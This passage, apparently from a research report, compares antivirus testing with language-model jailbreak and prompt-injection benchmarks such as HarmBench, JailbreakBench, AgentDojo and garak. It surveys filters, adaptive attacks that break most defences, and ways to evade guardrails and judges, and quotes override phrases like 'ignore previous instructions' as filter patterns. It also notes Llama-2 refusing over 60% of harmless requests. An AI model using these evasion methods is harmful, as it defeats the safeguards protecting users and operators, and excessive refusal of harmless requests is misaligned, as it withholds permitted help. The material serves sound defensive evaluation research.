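They compare their figures with a report from SurfRight, a company that offered a second scanner for checking a computer. Among about 107,000 users over 55 days, SurfRight found infections on 32% of the computers with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of those without protection. Its sample is far larger, but people often run a second scanner because they already suspect an infection, and SurfRight had an interest in finding infections.

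The Montreal trial gave better evidence of how much exposure to threats depends on the user. People who installed more applications had more detections. Those with high computer expertise made up 18% of all participants but 31% of those exposed to threats. Two users of the same product can therefore face quite different attacks, so no laboratory's test collection can be typical for both.

Trend Micro partly funded the study, and the researchers tested only one product, so they could not compare vendors. They estimate that a comparison would need at least 200 people per product for at least four months, or more than a thousand people for a handful of products. Most of the products would have changed by the end of such a trial. Researchers repeating the study in the same form would also struggle to observe targeted attacks, because few participants would ever receive one.

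### Three meanings of "held up better"

The claim that these tests held up better than the WildList could mean that their scores still separated good products from bad ones, predicted how products would do against later attacks, or predicted how many computers would get infected in ordinary use. The evidence for each is quite different.

Some antivirus tests still showed differences between products. In the *VB100 comparative review on Windows Server 2012* (2014), Agnitum's product earned its certificate by detecting all the malware on the WildList with no false positives. But Virus Bulletin described its detection in the Reactive and Proactive (RAP) test as "a little mediocre", particularly on malware that appeared after the product's updates were frozen. In AV-Comparatives' retrospective test, the highest and lowest scores among twelve products were more than 50 percentage points apart.

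The same products should do best when the tester repeats the test or tries a related one. A wide spread of scores is not enough, because random scores would also vary widely. According to AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven of twenty products got the top award against web threats. Six of those seven also got the top award in the March test with files, and the seventh, TotalAV, missed it only because of false alarms. Chance would have produced an overlap of three or four. The overlap is some evidence of consistency, but it is weaker than it looks because three of the six products use Avast's engine and the same laboratory ran both tests in the same months.

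The WildList could also still separate products when the tester made enough fresh copies of a listed virus, because detecting an old threat in new forms was harder than detecting a long list of single files. In October 2009, 11 of 26 products failed the VB100. Virus Bulletin had used large numbers of samples of two variants of one polymorphic virus, and it traced every failure at least partly to those variants.

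Retrospective tests and time-ordered evaluation provide the best evidence for predicting results on later attacks, because they measure those results directly. RAP covered a week or ten days, and TESSERACT covered two years, during which the order of the classifiers changed. Neither shows that a vendor with a good score this year will have one next year, after major changes to its product. The hand-built tests provide little evidence because they include few attacks, and AV-Comparatives expects vendors to have covered many of the missed ones by the time the report appears.

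All of these later attacks came from people targeting users in general, so the scores probably overstate how well a product protects against an attacker who has practised on it.

Only field studies can show whether antivirus tests predict infections in real use, and there are few of them. In *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) returned to the Montreal data and concluded that the product did worse in real use than in controlled tests. The study covered only one product and 50 people, and the comparison depends on how a tester treats adware.

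A much larger study by Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues used reports from Microsoft's Windows Defender and Malicious Software Removal Tool, which the company distributes to Windows computers. It compared antivirus products on the computers of people who had chosen the products themselves, and found that the rankings changed with users' age group, gender and socio-economic status. The study cannot cleanly separate the effect of a product from that of its users, because people who choose different products may also behave differently. It also relied on Microsoft's own tools to identify infections. But if the ranking does depend on who uses the products, a laboratory's single ranking cannot be right for everyone, even if the laboratory tests with new malware.

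Even the general benefit of antivirus software in practice is hard to measure. DeKoven, Randall and Mirian followed about 15,000 computers for six months because they believed nobody had firmly established how much common security practices, including using antivirus products, reduced the risk of a compromise.

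## How language-model probe sets work and what the antivirus record predicts for them

Antivirus testers had to choose which malware to use, how it would reach the product and what would count as a miss. People who test language models make the same choices about text. Which of these choices they fix in advance largely determines how quickly a score becomes outdated.

### From a harmful request to a score

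A typical probe set starts with a list of things a model should not do, which researchers call behaviours. An attack turns each behaviour into one or more inputs. The simplest attack is a template, a fixed text with a gap for the request. Other attacks use a search program that keeps changing the input until the model complies. The tester sends the inputs to the target, which may be a bare model or one with guardrails, and a judge decides which responses show that the attack succeeded.

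*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) standardised this process because earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different set-ups. Its 510 behaviours consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with background material and 110 with an image. One request with background material gives details about a voter and asks for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. Answers to such requests are hard to find with a search engine. One of the researchers searched Google for 20 randomly chosen behaviours from each of several sets, and found answers for half of those from the older AdvBench set but none of those with background material.

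For a behaviour y, an attack g and a model f, HarmBench defines the attack success rate as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y), for i from 1 to N

Here x_1 to x_N are the inputs that the attack generates, and f_T(x_i) is the model's response, cut off after T tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The judge c gives 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Changing T could shift the success rate by up to 30% with the simple judges of earlier papers, so HarmBench sets T at 512. HarmBench also makes the model choose the most likely next token every time.

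HarmBench specifies the harmful behaviours to test for but not the attack used to elicit them. Mazeika and colleagues tried 18 attack methods on 33 models and found no attack that worked on every model and no model that resisted every attack. They ask developers to tune attacks and defences on only 100 of the behaviours and keep the other 410 for the final test. But all the behaviours are public, so the separation depends on developers following the rule.

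*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 harmful requests, 45 of them from older sets, including HarmBench's, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The pairs help identify models that resist attacks by refusing too much. Meta's Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even without an added defence, so its low attack success rates are less impressive than they look.

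JailbreakBench also keeps a public store of successful jailbreaks and the models' responses. This is the closest equivalent of WildCore, the sample collection behind the WildList. Anyone can submit a new attack or defence to JailbreakBench. It limits responses to 150 tokens by default, so its results are not directly comparable with HarmBench's.

#### Tests for agents

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, test prompt injections against agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. They built four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tasks from a user and goals for an attacker, and the test pairs every task with every goal in the same environment:

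40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. A short program then checks whether the simulated bank made the transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

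Even an exact check can make a weak agent look safe, because the test counts an attack as unsuccessful if the agent tries to follow the injected instructions but fails to complete the transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and gave weaker models' failure to complete the attacker's task as one likely reason.

An AgentDojo attack is a small piece of code that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant, so testers can easily replace it. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted this flexibility because they thought a static benchmark would be of limited use. But the version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, comes with only one attack, a message that claims to take priority over earlier instructions. Anyone who keeps this default is running a fixed test, even though the software allows adaptive ones. The Inspect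 Evals *AgentDojo* page also mentions stronger attacks by the US and UK AI safety institutes, which have not made them public.

#### A scanner with many probes

garak is a free program, now maintained by NVIDIA, that runs many kinds of attack against a model or chatbot. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies. garak uses "probe" for a module that may send thousands of prompts, whereas a probe in the sense used here is one of those prompts. Other modules judge the responses or alter the prompts before sending them. One even checks whether the target lets through the EICAR string, the harmless text that antivirus products detect as a test.

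Most of the built-in modules follow a set plan, but some adapt to the model's responses. Derczynski and colleagues say it would be pointless to treat the results as a benchmark, partly because each user chooses what to run. They also expect fixed prompt sets to "rot" as developers correct the failures the prompts expose, until a high score reflects only the small part of the set that still resembles real use.

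| Tool | What stays fixed | What can vary | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Behaviours, response length, judge | Attack, model, defence | A trained classifier, or text matching for copyright |
| JailbreakBench | Requests, judge, jailbreaks already stored | Attack, defence, new submissions | A language model |
| AgentDojo | Tasks, attacker's goals and checks within a version | Planted text, agent, defence | A program that checks what happened |
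| garak | Prompts in most modules | Choice of modules, alterations, target | Keywords or classifiers |

#### Versions

garak changes much more than HarmBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench by the four types of behaviour in its 2024 paper. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists 0.18.0 as the current version in December 2026, with more than 190 modules.

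AgentDojo's tasks have changed enough to affect comparisons. Inspect Evals uses version 1.2.1, in which the workspace has 14 attacker goals instead of 6, and therefore 560 cases instead of 240. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* lists repeated corrections to the tasks and checks. One fixed a check that sometimes recorded a failure when the agent had done exactly what the attacker wanted. NIST's *agentdojo inspect 8efb0* (2025) is another version.

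Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of 31.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while AgentDojo's own leaderboard lists 47.7% for the same model and named attack. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures are close, at 8.5% and 7.3%. The leaderboard result for GPT-4o dates from June 2024, so changes to the tasks may explain part of the gap. Inspect Evals also runs the agent with different software. A reader who did not know which version each tester had used could easily mistake the 16-percentage-point fall for a better defence.

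### Prompt filters that resemble signatures

The simplest prompt filter looks for known phrases. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a comparison of guardrails for AI systems that review contracts, uses a filter with five phrase patterns as a baseline. The researchers took the patterns from published attacks before scoring any documents, so they did not tune the baseline to the test.

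*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a filter with a larger library of patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions" and "you are now". Before matching, the filter replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones, removes extra spaces and decodes text in Base64, a common way to write data as letters and digits. Antivirus emulators similarly let a virus decrypt itself before they searched for a signature. That worked because every encrypted copy decrypted to the same virus body, whereas a reworded prompt contains no original text for the filter to recover.

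Some filters therefore compare meaning. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then check how close a new input is to stored attacks. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tests one such scanner, Vigil, with a store of known attacks from two public collections. Vigil also uses a trained classifier and rules written in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts developed. A looser similarity threshold catches more rewordings but also flags more harmless text, the same trade-off that Kephart faced with near matches.

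*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) combines ten patterns with eight stored sentences. For a document x and stored sentences s_1 to s_8, the similarity score is

max over i of cos(e(x), e(s_i))

where e gives the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers wrote the eight sentences as paraphrases of the five types of injection that they used to attack the system. A test with those injections therefore mostly measures d_old, the share of listed attacks that a defence stops, even though no stored sentence has to match an injection word for word.

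Classifiers trained on known attacks can learn patterns that extend beyond those attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they handle paraphrases better than rules do, but often flag legitimate questions about attacks. For example, they may flag a student's question about how prompt injection works.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small classifiers on the internal activity of a Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They call these classifiers probes, but the term is unrelated to the test inputs in a probe set. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A language model used as the classifier handled unfamiliar kinds of input better but took far more computation to run. The researchers got the best results by using the small classifier for clear cases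 and sending the uncertain ones, fewer than 10%, to the language model. They acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Pattern rules are still used because they cost little to run. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions using 3,963 known phrases and variants, because machine-learning detectors were considered too expensive at that scale.

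### Rapid updates

Antivirus companies coped with new malware partly by sending out new signatures quickly. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* Attacks, describe how Cisco applies the same approach to prompts:

1. Every night, collect new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and add whatever Cisco's own teams have found.
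2. Score each threat and send the high-scoring ones to an analyst.
3. Have a language model draft a report, which the analyst checks and corrects.
4. If the attack has a recognisable form, write a YARA rule and run it on a large collection of stored prompts to look for false positives.
5. Release the rule to customers gradually.
6. Generate many examples of the attack and use them to retrain the classifiers, which takes longer.

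The priority score in the second step is

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source and E is the ease of carrying out the attack. Cisco counts an opportunity to write a signature towards E, so attacks that suit a rule get higher priority. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but it biases the rule set towards attacks that are easy to match. Marx and Dessmann had a similar worry about what vendors' reporters chose to submit to the WildList.

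The rules are meant as a stopgap until the retrained classifiers are ready. Checking a new classifier takes days or weeks because retraining can change its verdicts on prompts unrelated to the new attack. Cisco first runs the new classifier alongside the old one without letting it block anything, and keeps the old one available in case it has to switch back. Swanda and colleagues cite past antivirus updates that broke customers' systems as a reason for this caution.

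The paper reports that customer use has validated the system but gives no detection rates, so it is good evidence of how a rapid-update system can work but very little evidence of how much protection it provides. The system also depends on somebody noticing the attack. An injection written for one company's documents may never appear in a paper or blog, and customers do not always let Cisco keep their prompts. Even a stored prompt can go unrecognised, as F-Secure's copies of Flame did.

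Test sets can be updated too. 0DIN's *Probes* offers versioned packs that add newly disclosed jailbreaks to garak. These packs should keep a test closer to current attacks, at least until the developers of the tested systems start using them.

### Where the analogy holds

#### Public lists

Chao and colleagues expect developers to train models on their published jailbreaks, and count this as a benefit. It is a benefit, but each jailbreak that developers train on becomes less useful for testing. A probe set may also enter training data unintentionally, because developers train models on large amounts of material from the web.

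One of the stored attacks is a template called AIM, which was the most popular on a website for sharing jailbreaks. It worked for 90% of the harmful requests on Vicuna, an open model, and for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so well known, but it also failed on Llama-2, so a specific patch is not the only possible explanation. An attack that searched for effective wording succeeded on 78% of the same requests to GPT-4. A tester using only a list of popular templates might have concluded that GPT-4 was almost impossible to jailbreak.

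#### Cheap variants

garak can put a prompt into lower case, paraphrase it, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. An attacker can do all of this with an ordinary language model, while a virus writer might have needed weeks to write a mutation engine. Some of the variants will not work, just as some mechanically altered viruses did not, but the attacker finds out as soon as the target replies.

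#### Access to the defence

Anyone with an account can try prompts on a public chatbot. An attacker who downloads an open model or guardrail can test attacks on it in private, as malware writers tested their code against antivirus products on disconnected computers.

Practising unnoticed is harder on a hosted service, because the provider can see the failed attempts and suspend the account. The search attack on GPT-4 took an average of about 1,000 queries per request, not counting the work of preparing its template. Many refusals in a row on the same subject ought to attract attention, although an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. The attacker can also prepare on a similar open model and hope the attack transfers.

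### Where the analogy weakens

#### Models respond to meaning

A jailbreak has to convey the request to the model however it is worded, so a model that has learned to refuse a kind of help may recognise the request in wording that nobody has used before.

HarmBench provides some evidence that d_new, the share of unlisted attacks a defence stops, can be well above zero but falls as attacks become less like the training examples. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, an attack that searches for strings of text to add to a request. The model did better against every attack they tried, including ones it had not trained on, but it improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model writes persuasive prompts. A signature for one virus would not have given this much protection against unrelated viruses.

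A language model that can interpret more kinds of input also gives attackers more ways in, whereas a virus scanner rarely becomes easier to evade because it interprets files better. NVIDIA's garak page compares two OpenAI models on prompts in various encodings. The older model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, while the newer one was much more susceptible, likely because it could decode more of them.

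#### One update can reach everyone

Antivirus vendors had to get each new signature to every customer's computer, and some customers updated late. The provider of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. Published jailbreaks should therefore stop working sooner, since no out-of-date copies remain.

Open models are closer to old antivirus software because their developers cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Hosted providers may choose to release updates slowly, as Cisco does with new classifiers, because a bad update also reaches everyone at once.

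A hosted model can therefore become more or less vulnerable overnight, leaving its test result out of date. Mazeika and colleagues avoided closed models as judges partly because the models' owners can change them without warning.

#### The same prompt can have different results

A scanner with the same signatures and settings gives the same verdict on the same file each time. Language models usually choose among likely next tokens at random, so a prompt may fail several times and then succeed. If it succeeds with probability q on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

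1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after five independent tries and 64% after fifty. An attacker can gain a lot just by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench largely remove this randomness to make results repeatable. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did the same when it ran AgentDojo on 13 models. But a prompt that works one time in fifty under ordinary settings will then probably be recorded as a failure. garak sends each prompt five times by default, which catches more of these cases but would still miss that prompt about nine times in ten.

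#### Somebody has to judge the answer

Antivirus testers also disagreed about labels, especially for adware, but they could often check whether a program had changed a file or opened a connection. AgentDojo can make the same kind of check. A jailbreak tester has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful and does what the attacker asked. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried, even if the code it wrote would not run, because it tests willingness rather than skill.

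Chao and colleagues compared automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, plus 100 harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones. If a is the true attack success rate, a judge will report

a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

where FNR is the share of real successes that the judge misses and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. The last column of the table applies this to a true rate of 20%:

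| Judge | Agreement with experts | FPR | FNR | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 70% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 15% |

The same model could therefore appear to fail 15% or 70% of the time. The errors should be smaller in an ordinary test, because plain refusals are easier to judge than these examples. Llama-3-70B found no successes in several of JailbreakBench's experiments, which would be almost impossible if it wrongly counted 11.6% of refusals as successes.

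An attacker can also tune an attack to fool the judge. JailbreakBench does not let people use its judge while developing a submission, because a search program might find harmless responses that the judge labels harmful.

### Why the undecidability results do not transfer directly

Cohen proved that no program can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not. The proof does not apply to the usual kind of jailbreak test, so it does not show that perfect detection is impossible on such a test.

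Cohen's argument needs a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. A prompt is text and cannot run a guardrail by itself. The halting problem does not arise either if the model must stop after 512 tokens. Suppose the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, and a fixed judge always reaches a verdict. A detector can then avoid all mistakes, by that judge's standard, if it runs the model in private, shows the response to the judge and blocks the prompt whenever the judge calls the response harmful.

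This detector is roughly an output filter, and it takes about as much compute as answering the prompt. Its weakness is that the judge will let through an encoded answer it cannot decode. Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a jailbroken model can help a user get past an output filter by encoding its answer.

Some errors come from missing information, so more computing power cannot fix them. A security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same encryption code in the same words. If one should get help and the other should not, a detector given only the text cannot classify both requests correctly. HarmBench removes or rewrites most requests of this kind, so it leaves out some of the hardest decisions a guardrail has to make.

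Undecidability matters again for an agent that can write and run programs of any length, because deciding what those programs will do is close to Cohen's original problem. Time limits and restricted permissions can make the practical problem much smaller. Spinellis's result on viruses of limited length does not transfer directly either, because it concerns whether one program descends from another, and a guardrail can work without tracing a jailbreak's ancestry.

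### Five predictions

These predictions apply to fixed, public probe sets. Predictions 1 and 2 would also follow from ordinary overfitting, so confirming them would not show that jailbreak writers behave like malware writers. Predictions 3 and 4 depend more on what attackers do.

#### 1. Pass rates on public sets approach 100% and stop separating systems

Developers can see the probes and have a reason to fix the failures, which they can often do without solving the wider problem. Once several systems pass at least 98 of 100 probes, their ranking is mostly due to chance.

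The prediction applies to systems that developers maintain and to attacks that stay the same. A set of harmful requests such as HarmBench's could stay informative longer if testers keep pairing it with new attacks. Scores can also rise unevenly toward 100%, since products in the VB100 sometimes failed on fresh copies of a listed virus.

If current, well-maintained systems still scored very differently on a set that had been public for years, and ranked in the same order on new attacks, that would count against the prediction. A wide spread in scores would not be enough on its own, because differences in judges or in agents' competence could produce it.

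#### 2. Attacks newer than the defence succeed more often than listed ones

In the earlier formula, d_new should be lower than d_old. The gap should be largest for pattern rules and smaller for models that have learned to recognise harmful requests in many forms.

New attacks might succeed more often because attackers have become better at writing them. A fair comparison therefore needs a second system that was trained on neither the old attacks nor the new ones. If the new attacks outperform the old ones by the same margin on that system, the defence's familiarity with the old list doesn't explain the difference. If old and new attacks of similar strength succeeded equally often against several defences that nobody had updated in the meantime, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

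#### 3. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than the list suggests

Stored attacks that worked on one model give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve against another. Chao and colleagues make this point about the defences in JailbreakBench, which they tested with jailbreaks found on undefended models. An attacker who tries attacks on the defence itself can look for its particular gaps.

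The prediction would be wrong for a particular defence if skilled attackers who knew how it worked, and had plenty of time and queries, still did little better than the stored probes. A failed attempt with one automated method would be much weaker evidence against it. A provider might also keep success rates low by detecting and banning attackers while they search. That would protect the service but would not show that the model itself was robust.

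#### 4. A set's share of attacks met in use falls with age

This share is s in the formula. As developers block the attacks in a set, people will probably abandon them for ones that work. This could happen faster on hosted models than it did with malware, because a single update can stop a jailbreak from working on that service.

Some old attacks will persist because prompts are easy to copy and people still run old open models, much as old email worms lingered on infected machines. The use of old attacks should decline slowest among casual users and fastest among attackers who test what they send.

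This prediction is the hardest of the five to check. A search like the one in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* starts from known phrases, so it cannot measure how many attacks use unknown ones. Providers would need to sample traffic at random and identify the attacks without relying on the list of known phrases. If the share of attacks using those phrases stayed steady in such samples over several years, that would count against the prediction.

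#### 5. Old sets still catch regressions and unprotected systems

Old probes are still useful for finding regressions, which are faults that appear or return after an update. If a new version of a model fails probes that the previous version passed, the developer knows to look for one. Old probes can also reveal that a company has forgotten to switch on its guardrail. An old set can act as a smoke test, as the EICAR file does for antivirus software, and it can find more kinds of fault than that file because it tries many real attacks.

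A pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a guardrail has stored every probe in the set. The model behind the guardrail could lose most of its safety training and the score would stay perfect, so the developer would have to test the model without the guardrail to notice.

The prediction would be wrong, and old sets would lose even their value as smoke tests, if systems with known faults or no protection regularly scored as well on them as protected systems did. This could happen if every new model learned to refuse the old probes by default, perhaps from copies in its training data.

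## What fixed and adaptive tests of language models have found

Research since 2025 bears on all five predictions, but provides more evidence on some than others. Many teams have attacked defences and counted how many attacks succeeded, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies can see which attacks people use from day to day.

### Scores on public attacks

The first prediction was that well-maintained systems would pass nearly every probe in an old public set, so that their scores no longer told them apart. Nasr and colleagues found a clear case. They took 80 cases from AgentDojo's simulated office, chat and travel tasks, and tested each model alone and then with seven defences in turn. Their fixed test planted one standard message that comes with AgentDojo. Their adaptive test used a search program that kept revising the planted text, for up to 800 tries. The table gives the share of cases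 in which the agent carried out the attacker's task:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
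| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change how the prompt presents outside text, MELON runs the agent twice and compares the runs, and the other four are filters.

On GPT-5 Mini, all eight versions had a perfect score on the fixed test, so it was no help in choosing a defence. The search then broke between 47% and 81% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed test ranked the defences in nearly the same order as the search did, with Model Armor the main exception, but its scores were far too high for all of them.

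Well-known jailbreak tricks have also nearly stopped working on some of the best-maintained models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. For two of them, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Franco put every request through six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, for 46,956 prompts per model. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that it had worked. There were 80 successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%).

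That difference is too large to be due to chance, but it took almost 47,000 prompts to see it. On a random sample of 300 of those prompts, Opus 4.8 would have had a perfect score about 60% of the time and Fable 5 about 90% of the time.

Fixed tests still distinguish between smaller open models, but they sometimes rank them in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) studied a defence that fine-tunes a model to respond to a prompt containing an attack as it would to the same prompt without the attack. One version trains the model's output, and the other trains its internal activity. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections from one public set succeeded 28% of the time against output training and 39% against activity training. An attacker trained against each defended model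 succeeded in 57% of cases under output training and 37% under activity training, so a developer who chose by the fixed test would have picked the weaker defence.

### Attacks newer than the defence

The second prediction was that a defence would miss more of the attacks that appeared after it was built. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, came closest to a retrospective test of a jailbreak detector. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

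A second experiment suggests that the detector missed later jailbreaks mainly because it was out of date, rather than because the attacks had improved. Piet and colleagues retrained the same detector every week on its own verdicts, with no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Weekly retraining with human labels did no better. The later jailbreaks were therefore easy to recognise for a detector that had seen the ones immediately before them.

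The decline was modest, as predicted for a trained classifier. After nine months the old detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts works only while new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for it to label them correctly. The detector missed some machine-generated attacks of a kind absent from the training data. A slower method caught some of these by testing whether a suspected jailbreak also worked on other harmful requests.

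The data are old and partly artificial. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine only 76 templates from a single website with different harmful requests. The researchers used visitors' votes to estimate when each template was popular, and they assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector.

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, offer a reason for the slow decline. They found that most new jailbreaks reuse a common set of techniques, and that a model trained on varied combinations of these resisted unseen attacks well. But they also say that training on attacks often fails against new jailbreaks in practice. A defence's success against new attacks may therefore depend on how varied its training was.

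An experiment on prompt injection points the same way. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. They then tested it on AgentDojo with five families of fixed attack that were not in its training, and with a search program that adapted to it:

| Training | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search |
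|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Varied attacks from an attacking model | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Varied attacks, plus checking each action against the user's request | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Training a model on a few fixed attacks did little to protect it against other fixed attacks. The researchers got varied attacks by rewarding the attacking model for strategies unlike its earlier ones. In a pilot without that reward, the attacking model settled on two templates. Training the defended model on those attacks raised the success rate of one unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

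*RedDarwin* (2026) compared published jailbreak techniques with versions evolved from them. Across 14 techniques and four models, the average success rate was 21% for the published versions and 51% for the evolved ones. Against the most resistant model, the rate rose only from 7% to 10%.

This is weaker evidence than the detector experiment, because the evolved versions may be stronger attacks against any model. But on one of the four models, seven published techniques never worked, while the evolved versions of six of them worked at least half the time. This suggests that developers had dealt with the published forms specifically.

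### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The third prediction, that adaptive attackers would do far better than fixed lists suggest, has the most evidence behind it.

#### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues selected 12 recent defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each one they chose the attack they expected to work best from four kinds:

- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text;
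- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own results;
- search, in which a language model proposes revisions of earlier attempts;
- people.

All four follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the response, keeps the promising attempts and revises them. Most of the 12 defences ended with a success rate above 90%. Besides the seven in the table above, the researchers tested these five:

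| Defence | Approach | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96%, compared with a reported 2% on fixed attacks |
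| Data Sentinel | Gives a detector model a secret test task | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

PIGuard did best of the filters, at 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. Some of its apparent resistance may come from blocking too much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if someone tuned the filter to a practical false positive rate.

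These attackers could see the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper. Such information can help an attacker. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence and 95% with full information. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence would do somewhat worse than the headline figures, though 76% is still a high success rate.

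The success rates also count different things. In the AgentDojo tests, the fixed message got one try per case, while the search succeeded if any of up to 800 tries worked. Repetition alone can raise a success rate. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its tests of agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. When the institute repeated its attacks, average success rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Two independent tries at 57% would have given 82%, so the tries were evidently not independent, presumably because some attacks worked almost at once and others hardly ever did.

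Nobody gave AgentDojo's fixed message 800 tries, so part of the gap that Nasr and colleagues found may come from repetition.

#### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked AgentDojo cases through a web page, without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They beat all 40 challenges.

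The comparison between people and the search program covered 29 pairings of a defence and a model. At least one participant succeeded in every pairing, while the program succeeded in 69%. But up to several hundred people attempted each challenge, while the program ran only once, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three participants tried all 29 pairings. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. One skilled person therefore did roughly as well as one run of the program, and the participants as a group probably succeeded in every pairing largely because so many different people tried.

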